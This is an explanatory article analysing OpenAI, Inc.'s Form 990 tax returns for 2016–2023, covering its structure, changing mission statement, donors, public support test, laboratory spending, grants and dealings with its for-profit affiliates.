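# OpenAI, Inc.'s Form 990 filings and the nonprofit's charitable spending, 2016–2023

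## What was OpenAI, Inc., and what does a Form 990 show?

OpenAI, Inc. was the charity behind the company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as tax-exempt in November 2016. It ran the laboratory itself until 2019, when it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that took over the research and raised money from investors. The charity kept control of the partnership. After a restructuring in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the shares in the business.

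Like most US charities, OpenAI, Inc. had to file a Form 990 with the IRS every year. Its eight returns for 2016 to 2023 are the main public record of its finances, and journalists and campaigners have relied heavily on them. They are easy to misread, mostly because the charity and the business shared a name but filed separately.

### The charity and the companies under it

The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2017) included in its registration papers for California's charity regulator, has a Delaware stamp dated 8 December 2015 and describes a "non-stock corporation", which has no shareholders. The board controls the charity, and by 2023 the directors were also its only members, which gave them the power to elect the board.

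OpenAI (2019) said it created the partnership, announced in March 2019, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI, Inc. owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, meaning the partner with the power to run it. OpenAI LP controlled an operating company, OpenAI LLC. Investors and employees held interests in the profits of OpenAI LP, up to a cap, and any profits above the caps would go to the charity.

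The entities listed under the nonprofit changed. By 2022 there was a second partnership, Aestas LP, alongside OpenAI LP, and for 2023 the charity listed OpenAI Global LLC and OpenAI Holdings LLC in place of OpenAI LP. OpenAI GP LLC remained throughout. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also described the for-profit as having been under the nonprofit since 2019.

### What the form contains

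According to *Openai Inc*, the charity's page in ProPublica's database of tax returns, every organisation the IRS recognises as tax-exempt must file each year. Those with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may use a shorter form, and the smallest send only an electronic postcard. OpenAI, Inc. took in under $50,000 in both 2021 and 2022 but held roughly $19 million in assets, and it filed the full form.

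The return for a calendar year is due the following May, and the IRS grants a six-month extension to any filer that asks. OpenAI, Inc. signed its 2020 and 2023 returns in mid-November of the following year. Readers therefore had to wait about 22 months to see a grant made in January 2023.

An officer signs the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* under penalty of perjury, declaring that it is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge. Chris Clark, then chief operating officer and secretary, signed OpenAI's return for 2020, and Altman signed the one for 2023. An outside accounting firm prepared both using information from the charity. The filer supplies its own figures and must state whether they were audited, but the IRS does not require an audit.

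For both 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Inc. reported that the charity had no separate audit but that independent auditors had covered it in consolidated statements, which combine the accounts of a group of related entities. Those statements would presumably give an outsider far more information about the business than any Form 990 does, but only hospital operators have to say on the form whether they attached their audited accounts. In 2020 OpenAI, Inc. said its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were available on request. By 2023 it said it made no documents public "except as required by law".

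Section 6104 of the tax code requires a charity to let the public inspect its returns and its original application for exemption. The main exception is information about donors. The public copy of OpenAI, Inc.'s 2020 return shows that contributions came to $2.66 million that year, but it has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name and the amount of the donation.

Behind the main form come lettered schedules. These are the ones that matter for OpenAI, Inc.:

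| Schedule | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | Five years of contributions, and the test of whether the charity has broad public support |
| B | Large donors, with identities withheld from the public copy |
| D | Detail behind the balance sheet, such as property and other assets, and a note on uncertain tax positions |
| I | US organisations that received more than $5,000 in grants, with amount and purpose; grants to US individuals by type |
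| J | Pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff, split between the charity and related organisations |
| O | Free-text explanations of answers elsewhere on the form |
| R | Related organisations, and the charity's transactions with them |

The main form also sorts spending by function. "Program service expenses" are whatever the filer assigns to its charitable work, including grants to others. In the 2022 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI, Inc. reported $907,331 in program service expenses, of which $363,333 was grants. The grants figure therefore leaves out some of the charitable spending it reported, and the total is its own classification, which can't be taken as independently checked.

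Revenue causes the most confusion. OpenAI, Inc. reported total revenue of $44,485 for 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Form 990 covers the legal entity that files it, whereas under ordinary accounting rules a parent adds the revenue of the businesses it controls to its own. OpenAI GP LLC is an exception because it has a single owner, so the tax code treats its accounts as the owner's, but OpenAI, Inc. reported no income or assets there. A partnership such as OpenAI LP pays no income tax. It divides its income and losses among the partners according to their agreement, and each partner reports its own share. A charity can therefore have full control of a partnership and still have no income or losses from it to report, if the agreement allocates it none that year.

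For 2022, OpenAI, Inc. reported zero as its share of OpenAI LP's income and assets. In its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it explained that it held a small investment interest, received in exchange for the assets it had first contributed, and the right to all profits distributed above the caps. It also said it "was not allocated any income or loss in 2023".

In its Form 990 descriptions of each year's work, OpenAI, Inc. credited itself with GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, each time "through its control" of the for-profit. The financial figures in the same returns leave out the for-profit's money. This is legal and quite possibly correct, but it makes any simple ratio of achievements to spending meaningless.

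### The legal yardstick

OpenAI, Inc.'s charitable purpose has been stated in more than one way. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the later restructuring, quotes the articles of incorporation in *An Open Letter*. They give the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a January 2024 letter to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen quotes older wording from the charity's registration in that state, which describes research to "advance digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

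Under the AGI wording, a charity could defend almost any commercial activity as a means to its goal. The older wording, at least on a natural reading, also restricts how the charity pursues its goal, so a business with outside investors is harder to fit under it.

The older wording also appears in the application for tax exemption, which OpenAI gave to the Associated Press. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes the application. At that stage the charity's assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, one of four founding directors. It planned to train an AI agent to solve many kinds of games, build a robot for housework, and develop technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. It told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing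 commercial products or equipment". It also said it would publish its results regularly, release software under open-source licences, and keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

OpenAI later entered joint ventures and sold products, but that alone probably does not put it in breach. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable LLP who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that a charity may change its plans but must report the change on its annual returns, which OpenAI had done. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the mission had stayed constant while the methods had changed with the technology, and that commercial partnerships had helped. The application is best read as evidence of what the IRS believed it was exempting, and does not bind the charity the way its articles do.

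Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which grants the tax exemption, requires a charity to work for public purposes and forbids it to serve private interests in any substantial way. A charity may pay salaries, buy services at a fair price and own a business, but insiders may not take its earnings. A charity that controls a partnership with private investors must show that the investors' interests do not take priority over its public purposes.

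Filers must state on Form 990 whether they have a written policy for weighing joint ventures and protecting their exemption. OpenAI, Inc. answered no for 2020 and listed the steps it had taken instead. It controlled the general partner, and the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profit for the other partners. Contracts with the charity had to be at arm's length or better for the charity, and the partnership could not engage in activities that would endanger the exemption. In the 2023 return, OpenAI replaced that last safeguard with a description of a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through to the Organization". On paper this is a weaker assurance, because it concerns keeping the business's activities from affecting the charity's tax position rather than restricting what the business can do, though the change in wording may reflect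 only the switch to new entities.

Tax law splits 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations, and the charity's classification determined which rules applied to its spending. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and it and its insiders together usually may not own more than 20% of any one business. A public charity has no fixed payout and no such general limit on business holdings.

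OpenAI, Inc. filed as a public charity based on the calculation in Schedule A. The filer adds up five years of support, then counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of that total. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. The organisation passes if the counted support is at least a third of the total. For 2016 to 2020 the total was $133.3 million, so the limit per donor was about $2.67 million. OpenAI, Inc. excluded $41.0 million above that limit, leaving $92.1 million, or 69.1%. Because it passed, a year of small grants did not break any payout rule.

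### The mission line, 2016 to 2024

Near the top of Form 990, the filer briefly describes its mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares OpenAI's answers year by year and notes that the IRS can use the description in judging whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. The description is still weaker than the charity's articles, because the charity can rewrite it every November without a formal amendment.

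The 2016 text opened with the wording from the application, including "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It then expressed the wish to help the world build safe AI technology and spread its benefits widely, and ended with the promise "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI dropped the promise from its 2018 return, which was due in 2019, the year it announced the partnership. In the 2020 return, it made small edits, cutting "as a whole" after "humanity".

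OpenAI changed its mission statement more substantially in 2021. It replaced advancing "digital intelligence" with building "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and it now aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself rather than help the world build it. For 2022 it added the word "safely", making the mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". It kept the same text for 2023. In its 2024 Form 990, it replaced the paragraph with one sentence stating that the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, weeks after the restructuring, so the wording dates from late 2025 even though the form is for 2024.

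The change drew attention in February 2026, mostly because the word "safely" was missing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, had spotted it while reading the return. He sees the edits as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He grants that OpenAI still talks about safety on its website, but argues that boards are hard to hold to account for something their mission doesn't mention. Gioino (2026) covered the story for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, but made two errors. The word "safely" was in only two of the earlier filings, for 2022 and 2023, although the phrase "safe AI technology" had been there from the start. The nine returns contain six wordings, which makes five changes, not six.

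OpenAI had already used the new sentence in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and in the 2019 post announcing the partnership, where it continued "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". For years the company had one mission on its website and a longer one on its tax return, and in 2025 it changed the return to match the website. OpenAI still uses the older language a page later in the 2024 return, where it refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". This makes it difficult to read the removal of "safely" as a decision to abandon safety.

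The other deletion seems more telling. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" appeared in all eight returns for 2016 to 2023, including five for years in which the charity controlled a business with investors. It was the only phrase in the mission statement that limited how OpenAI could pursue its goal, and the new statement contains no such limit.

According to Gioino, OpenAI replied that it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This probably doesn't answer Ebrahim at all. The statement quotes the rephrased mission in the exact words of the 2019 post, including "safe AGI", so it seems to describe that earlier rewording.

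A better answer to Ebrahim is the California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI over the restructuring, an agreement Ebrahim himself cites. It requires the for-profit's board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This binds the directors more tightly than a line on a tax return did. But the mission no longer mentions safety, so the board largely decides how much safety the mission requires.

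## How much was the nonprofit given, and what did the money pay for?

Donors gave OpenAI, Inc. $138.2 million between 2016 and 2023, and 94% of it arrived in the first four years. The spending came earlier still. Of $113.3 million in expenses, $91.5 million fell in 2016–2018, when the charity was running the laboratory itself. These are the yearly figures, from ProPublica:

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Total expenses | Net assets at year end |
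|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 | $7,129,835 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $11,728 | $1,389,564 | $19,885,602 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $44,485 | $1,294,149 | $18,635,938 |
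| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $5,363,248 | $2,866,846 | $21,132,340 |
| Total | $138,200,286 | $137,838,344 | $113,328,932 | |

Revenue exceeded expenses by $24.5 million over the eight years, but the charity ended 2023 with $21.1 million in net assets. The difference is an adjustment of about $3.4 million in 2018. In every other year, the change in net assets equals revenue minus expenses to the dollar.

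Contributions peaked in 2018 partly because a donor paid a $20 million pledge that year that had been made in 2017, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018. The return counts the money when it arrived, while the audited accounts count it when the donor promised it. In the audited accounts, contributions fell from about $53.2 million in 2017 to $29.9 million in 2018, before OpenAI created the for-profit.

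### The billion-dollar pledge

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that backers including Altman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion. Contributions for 2016–2019 came to $130,510,989, or 13% of the amount committed. OpenAI cites the same figure, rounded to $130.5 million, as its total donations, so its total excludes the $7.7 million it received from 2020 to 2023.

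The nonprofit received less than the $1 billion pledged, but the pledge was loose from the start. The launch announcement said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. In emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion because a smaller number would sound hopeless, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. In its 2018 return, OpenAI described only one formal promise, the $20 million.

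Filers leave donated services out of contributions on Form 990, so the count might also omit free computing, but this probably doesn't explain much, at least for 2018. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a web page that reproduces the 2018 return from IRS data, the auditors' revenue figure differed from the return's only by the $20 million pledge. If the auditors had recorded a large gift of services as revenue, there should have been a second difference.

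### Tracing the donors

As a public charity, OpenAI, Inc. could leave its donors' names off the public copy of Schedule B, whereas a private foundation would have had to disclose them.

Reporters have instead traced gifts through the donors' records. A private foundation lists its grants on its own public return, and a public charity lists its larger US grants on Schedule I. TechCrunch used such filings in 2023 to check Musk's statements about his giving. Some donors also announce their gifts. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, announced a grant of $30 million over three years from 2017.

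The method fails for individuals who give directly. It also works badly for donor-advised funds, which are accounts people hold at a sponsoring charity, because the charity reports each grant as its own and does not name the person who recommended it. Court papers from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit helped with his donations, because both sides had to state what he had given and through whom.

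The amount Musk says he donated has fallen over time. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million. Two months later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. His 2024 complaint put it at more than $44 million, and by early 2026 his lawyers were using about $38 million. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

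The first number is almost certainly too high. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the returns show that the charity had received $96.9 million from all its donors by the end of that year. The later figures are all possible. Musk would have supplied about a third of the $130.5 million if he gave $44 million, and about 29% if he gave $38 million. His lawyers described the $38 million as 60% of OpenAI's early funding, which implies a total of about $63 million, an amount the charity passed during 2018. Musk was clearly a major donor, and probably the largest in the early years, but most of the money came from others.

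According to evidence at the 2026 trial, Musk routed $10 million through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. This fits the 2016 return. Total contributions that year, minus the one non-cash gift that Siviq lists ($3,784,637), were exactly $10,000,000. The public return does not name the donor, but if this was the YC.org money, Musk supplied all the cash donated in OpenAI's first full year.

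The non-cash gift was probably a forgiven loan. OpenAI, Inc. valued it at "Loan Balance" and reported $34,637 in interest expenses for the year. Subtracting that interest from the gift leaves $3,750,000, which suggests that someone lent the charity $3.75 million and then forgave the debt with interest. Altman is the obvious candidate, because ABC News reports that the charity's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from him. The charity may have drawn only part of that loan, which would explain why the amounts differ, but the evidence linking him to the gift is circumstantial.

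### The public support test

The anonymous donors matter for the charity's legal status too, because its standing as a public charity depends on how much of their giving counts as public support. In the 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, total support for 2016–2020 was $133,339,759, so the 2% cap came to $2,666,795 per donor. Contributions made up $133,172,450 of the total, and OpenAI, Inc. excluded $41,040,826 of them as above the cap:

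($133,172,450 − $41,040,826) ÷ $133,339,759 = 69.1%

Gifts from governments and publicly supported charities are exempt from the 2% cap. Without them, a charity needs at least 17 donors to reach the required third, because 16 donors at 2% each reach only 32%. OpenAI, Inc. would have needed at least 35 donors to reach $92.1 million with capped gifts alone. More likely, a large part of the money came through other charities, including sponsors of donor-advised funds, and counted in full.

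One objection to the test is that a rich individual can send millions through another charity and have the money count as public support, even though one person chose to give it. Tax regulations partly address this by removing the exemption when the original donor earmarked the gift for the final recipient. Capping the $10 million Musk gave through YC.org would lower the 2020 result to about 64%. Capping $44 million as a single gift from Musk, assuming OpenAI, Inc. had counted all of it in full, would lower it to about 38%. The charity would still have passed in either case, so the objection matters little for 2020.

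The later results moved a great deal. In OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022, the charity reported 68.0% for 2021 and 53.6% for 2022. It then reported a much higher share for 2023 and 2024:

| Return | Years counted | Total support | Cap per donor | Excluded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016–2020 | $133,339,759 | $2,666,795 | $41,040,826 | 69.1% |
| 2022 | 2018–2022 | $86,382,626 | $1,727,653 | $39,825,320 | 53.6% |
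| 2023 | 2019–2023 | $41,777,243 | $835,545 | $0 | 98.8% |
| 2024 | 2020–2024 | $8,868,826 | $177,377 | $0 | 86.8% |

The jump in the 2023 Form 990 looks odd because the cap had halved, yet no donor exceeded it. If the filings are consistent, the capped donors must have given in 2018, because all the excluded money disappeared when that year left the five-year window, and the large gifts of 2019 must have come from charities exempt from the cap. In that case, there were at most five capped donors, who together gave at least $41.5 million of the $49.9 million received in 2018. Alternatively, OpenAI, Inc. may have changed how it classified some donors or made a mistake. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the full Schedule B.

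The same arithmetic narrows down the source of the $5.0 million gift in 2023 but doesn't identify the donor. The cap would have applied to an individual giving directly, a company such as Microsoft, or OpenAI's own for-profit. Since OpenAI, Inc. excluded nothing in 2023 or 2024, the money came either from a body exempt from the cap, most likely another charity, or from at least 29 separate donors. A donor-advised fund would fit, in which case the person behind the gift could be anyone.

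This donor's status affects the result more than Musk's did, because the 2023 gift makes up most of the five-year total in the 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. If one private donor had given it, the result would have been about 32%, just under the required third, even with every other contribution counted in full. The charity would still have qualified for 2024, because an organisation that misses the third keeps its status if it passed the year before, and it would have passed in 2023 with about 89% even with the $5.0 million gift capped. A second miss in a row would have been more serious, though an organisation with at least 10% can still qualify on its facts and circumstances.

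These returns indicate that OpenAI, Inc. has not become a private foundation. For 2024 it filed an ordinary Form 990, with a Schedule A claiming public support. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a profile on a website for grant-seekers, wrongly attributes the charity's 2024 figures to Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. The new name may have caused the confusion, but it does not change the charity's tax status. The return for 2025, the year of the restructuring, was not due until November 2026 with the usual extension, and ProPublica's list ends with 2024.

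### Three years of laboratory spending

OpenAI, Inc. made no grants in 2016, 2017 or 2018. It spent the whole $91.5 million on running its own laboratory, and assigned about 94% of its expenses in 2016 and 89% in 2018 to its charitable programme. Counting only grants would therefore miss all of its charitable spending in these years, which were its most active.

At first the money went mostly to researchers. Pay and benefits came to $7.1 million in 2016, or 63% of expenses. More than a third of that went to two people. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, received about $808,000. Musk and Altman took no pay. The board said it set top salaries using data on comparable jobs, the usual safeguard against overpaying insiders. The salaries were high for a charity, but OpenAI was competing with Google and Facebook for the same small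 group of researchers.

In 2018, the charity spent more on computing than on pay. Its cloud computing bill rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to reportedly about $7.9 million in 2017 and $30.6 million in 2018. Pay and benefits were $15.8 million in 2017 and $15.4 million in 2018. Over the three years, pay and computing together took roughly $79 million, or 86% of all spending. The rest went on expenses such as rent, legal fees, travel and conferences.

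In its first year the laboratory released a test version of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for comparing learning algorithms. It also published several research papers and set up a safety team. In 2018 it trained a robot hand to manipulate objects and built a system that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. It did this by scaling up its algorithms, which required far more computing.

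These numbers support part of OpenAI's case for creating a for-profit. Computing costs had roughly quadrupled in a year, and expenses exceeded contributions for the first time. At the end of 2018, the charity had net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that year's rate of spending. But the numbers don't show that a capped-profit partnership was the only solution. The charity raised another $33.6 million in 2019, which would have covered about eight months at the 2018 rate.

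### The 2018 balance sheet

The charity's thin reserves were partly the result of $23.8 million in liabilities, up from $3.4 million a year earlier. Siviq's copy of the return breaks them down:

| Liability at the end of 2018 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deferred revenue | $15,339,251 |
| Accounts payable and accrued expenses | $5,650,918 |
| Payroll | $1,419,648 |
| Lease | $1,344,079 |

Most of this was deferred revenue rather than borrowing. Deferred revenue is money that an organisation has received but cannot yet count as income, for instance because it has not met a donor's conditions. OpenAI, Inc. did not explain the deferred revenue in Schedule O. It held $18.9 million in cash in its main accounts at the time, so most of that cash may have been deferred revenue.

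One possibility is that donors paid early and the charity counted their gifts in 2019, in which case it already had some of that year's $33.6 million before the year began. Another is that the money belonged to the planned partnership. The charity's liabilities had fallen to $267,941 by the end of 2019, which is consistent with either explanation because it had moved the laboratory into the for-profit by then. The charity also owed about $3.0 million to insiders, a category that covers directors, officers and major donors, at the end of 2017, and owed them nothing a year later.

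The charity began 2018 with $7,129,835 in net assets and spent $1,580,378 more than it took in that year. That should have left $5,549,457, but it reported $2,172,385. In Schedule O, OpenAI attributed the $3,377,072 difference to a "Net Audited Financial Statement Adj Not Reflected On Return" and gave no further reason.

The audited expenses for 2018 match those on the return, and the audited revenue differs only by the $20 million pledge. The $3.4 million adjustment therefore can't have come from anything that happened in 2018, provided that the closing balance on the return matches the audited one. The most likely cause is that the auditors had recorded higher costs or lower income for 2016 and 2017 than the charity had put on its returns. OpenAI, Inc. also reported on the return that it had not discovered any significant diversion of its assets in 2018. The adjustment looks like late bookkeeping,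 and it amounts to about 2.5% of the charity's revenue over the eight years.

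## What did the nonprofit do after the for-profit took over its research?

From 2019 on, OpenAI, Inc. was a small grant-maker that also held an office lease and controlled a fast-growing business. It had made no grants in 2016–2018. Between 2019 and 2023 it gave away $13.5 million, or $3.5 million without a single $10 million gift in 2020. This is how it divided its expenses, with 2024 for comparison:

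| Year | Grants | Pay and benefits | Other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $150,000 | $615,645 | $2,567,272 |
| 2020 | $10,250,005 | $881,719 | $1,858,819 |
| 2021 | $75,000 | $327,614 | $986,950 |
| 2022 | $363,333 | $129,205 | $801,611 |
| 2023 | $2,641,712 | $0 | $225,134 |
| 2024 | $7,610,333 | $14,076 | $150,899 |

In 2019, 2021 and 2022, the charity spent more on running itself than on grants. It had about $17 million in cash at the end of both 2021 and 2022, but made grants totaling $438,333 over those two years.

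### How the laboratory left the books

OpenAI, Inc.'s 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* repeats its main 2019 figures in the prior-year column. The nonprofit reported $615,645 in pay and benefits for 2019, about two weeks' worth at the 2018 rate of $15.4 million a year. Either the researchers moved to OpenAI LP's payroll around the start of 2019, before OpenAI announced the partnership in March, or OpenAI LP reimbursed the nonprofit for their wages.

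The same column lists other revenue of minus $1,647,271, with no explanation. On Schedule A, where filers leave out gains and losses on capital assets, OpenAI, Inc. reported $19,688 of other income for 2019, which implies a loss of $1,666,959 elsewhere. This was most likely a loss on equipment and other property that the charity transferred to OpenAI LP, but it could also have been the charity's share of the partnership's first losses.

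Either way, the charity gave up a laboratory on which it had spent $91.5 million, but its accounts show a cost of a few million dollars at most. Accounting rules generally treat research as an expense in the year it happens, so the algorithms and expertise that OpenAI had built up were probably never on the balance sheet. As a result, nobody can use these figures to work out what the business received.

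### Ten million dollars for basic income

The $10 million gift went to UBI Charitable, a charity in Oakland, California. UBI stands for universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. OpenAI, Inc. listed the gift's purpose only as "Support". The gift used about a third of the net assets OpenAI, Inc. had at the start of 2020 and makes up 74% of all its grants for 2019–2023.

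In later returns, OpenAI, Inc. listed "sponsoring a comprehensive basic income study" among its charitable work. No other grant in the lists for 2020, 2022 or 2023 fits that description, so UBI Charitable probably used the money for the study or passed it on to whoever ran it. OpenAI, Inc. did not report how much of the money UBI Charitable had spent, or on what.

Altman had backed basic income research since 2016, when he ran Y Combinator, so the cause was close to his own interests. In its 2020 return, OpenAI, Inc. reported that it had not made a grant to an officer, director, founder or large donor, or to an entity that such people controlled at the 35% level. If correct, that answer rules out the most obvious kind of self-dealing but not looser ties. OpenAI, Inc. could probably have given the same answer if one of its officers merely sat on the recipient's board. UBI Charitable is itself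 a 501(c)(3) organisation, and readers can check its own filings to see who ran it and where the money went.

The other nine gifts listed for 2020 went to eight organisations, mostly civil rights and racial justice groups. Black Girls Code received $49,766, the Tides Foundation $45,556 in two gifts, the ACLU Foundation $42,945 and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund $36,777. Smaller amounts went to Campaign Zero, the Equal Justice Initiative, the Thurgood Marshall College Fund and the Southern Poverty Law Center. The individual amounts look arbitrary, but with $1,129 that OpenAI, Inc. did not itemise, they total $250,005, which looks like a $250,000 budget split several ways, perhaps to match employees' donations.

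### Grants from 2021 to 2024

The $75,000 granted in 2021 may have gone to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. OpenAI named the AI Index as a past recipient in its 2022 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, but the index isn't in the grant lists for 2020, 2022 or 2023, so OpenAI probably made the grant in 2019 or 2021.

OpenAI, Inc. listed two recipients for 2022. Duke University received $333,333 for research, and NYX Arts LLC, a San Francisco company, received $30,000 for "Community Engagement on AI Impact". Duke received another $333,333 in 2023, which suggests a $1 million award in three instalments.

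The list was much longer in 2023. These are all of that year's grants, from the 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | $395,000 | Ethics and journalism |
| Duke University | $333,333 | AI morality research |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | AI safety research |
| Operation HOPE | $250,000 | Research on AI and economic opportunity |
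| Harvard College | $110,000 | Democratic inputs to AI |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $110,000 | Inclusive.AI |
| University of Michigan | $110,000 | Democratic AI processes |
| University of Washington | $108,000 | Democratic inputs to AI |
| Energize AI Inc | $106,000 | Democratic inputs to AI |
| Institute for Meaning Alignment | $104,000 | Democratic fine-tuning |
| AI to Benefit People | $100,000 | Democratic inputs to AI |
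| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Khanmigo for school districts |
| Creative Commons | $50,000 | Research support |
| One individual in the US | $106,000 | Research on AI systems |
| Organisations in Europe and East Asia (four grants) | $288,000 | AI research |
| One individual in East Asia | $38,046 | Democratic inputs to AI |

About $1.2 million, or 45% of the total, seems to have gone to a single programme that paid for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. This includes the foreign grants, because OpenAI, Inc. described them in the same way, and the $106,000 grant to an American individual, because it is about the same size as the others. The public part of the form identifies foreign recipients only by region.

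Most of these grants are plainly related to the charity's mission, more so than the 2020 gifts. The Khan Academy grant is a little awkward because it helped schools use Khanmigo, a tutoring program that runs on the for-profit's models. That may well be good for pupils, and $100,000 is trivial next to the for-profit's revenue, but no other listed grant benefits the business so obviously.

In 2024 the charity gave away $7.6 million, nearly three times as much as in 2023 and more than twice its combined grants for 2019–2023, excluding the UBI Charitable gift. According to the 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it supported AI alignment and safety research and "economic empowerment initiatives". It answered no to the questions about larger grants to individuals and foreign recipients, so nearly all the money must have gone to US organisations. Revenue was only $691,271, so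 the charity paid for the increase from its reserves, and its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million.

### The for-profit's products as charitable accomplishments

On Form 990, the IRS asks a charity to describe its three largest programmes, "as measured by expenses". For 2020, OpenAI, Inc. described one programme, with expenses of $10,864,866. The description covered GPT-3, the image model Image GPT, the music generator Jukebox, the interface that let developers use GPT-3 in their own apps, and OpenAI Scholars, a training programme for people from underrepresented groups. It did not mention basic income or any of the organisations that received grants, even though grants made up 94% of the expenses.

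On its own, that entry could easily mislead a reader into thinking the charity had spent $10.9 million on GPT-3. Apart from the grants, its programme expenses were $563,524 in fees for services and $51,337 in cloud computing, which a donor had supplied free. Cloud computing had cost it $30.6 million in 2018.

OpenAI described its work more clearly in the 2022 return, which listed the charity's own grants and studies first, then what it had achieved "through its control" of OpenAI LP, including the image generator DALL·E 2, the speech-recognition model Whisper and ChatGPT. That year's largest programme expense was office space, at $401,000, compared with $363,333 for grants.

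For 2023, OpenAI listed GPT-4 and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models, among the milestones reached through the for-profit. The list also includes "over $15M" in grants and API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) for nonprofits, social benefit organisations and research. This is separate from the $2.6 million in grants that the charity itself paid. It is also much harder to check, because OpenAI did not say how much was cash, who received the grants and credits, or whether it valued the credits at their retail price or what they cost to provide.

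OpenAI also didn't clearly separate the charity's giving from the for-profit's. It named the American Journalism Project, a fund for local news, as one of the charity's partners, alongside Duke and New York University. But the American Journalism Project isn't in the charity's Schedule I for 2023, which lists recipients of more than $5,000, so any gift above that amount in 2023 must have come from the for-profit.

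Including the products in the filings is defensible. If the business was controlled by the charity and pursued the charity's mission, GPT-4 was arguably a more important part of the charity's work than any grant.

### Rent, staff and reimbursements

On its Form 990 for 2023, OpenAI, Inc. ticked "Yes" to having followed a written joint-venture policy, but it wrote in Schedule O that it did not have one, so the "Yes" looks like a mistake.

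The listed safeguards included an arm's-length rule for contracts, which matters because the charity and the business shared an office and some staff. In Schedule R for 2020, OpenAI, Inc. reported $3,195,448 for facilities shared with OpenAI LP and $691,685 for shared employees. It also reported $3,887,133 in reimbursements from OpenAI LP, which is the sum of the other two amounts, so adding all three would count the same money twice. The charity also sold assets to OpenAI LP for $208,690.

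The nonprofit received a further $515,000 in rent that year, apparently not from a related organisation, since it reported leasing no property to any.

For 2022 the charity reported $3,752,097 for property leased to OpenAI LP, $421,900 for shared facilities and $4,113,078 in reimbursements. None of this is included in its total revenue of $44,485, so it must have subtracted the reimbursements from its costs. The $421,900 exactly equals its own bill for office space. If the lease and shared facilities amounts together made up the cost of one office, the charity was paying about 10% of it. That seems a lot for an organisation with two employees, though the head count alone isn't enough to determine how much space it needed.

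The 2023 figures are harder to reconcile. The charity leased property worth $2,426,005 to OpenAI Global LLC, one of the newer operating companies, but reported reimbursements of only $535,966 and no office costs of its own. The business may have paid the landlord directly. The amount affiliates owed the charity rose from $1,080,403 to $1,608,998 during the year.

OpenAI, Inc. reported that it valued all these dealings at fair market value. It did not have to attach the leases or any appraisal, so an outsider can't check whether the charity got a fair price.

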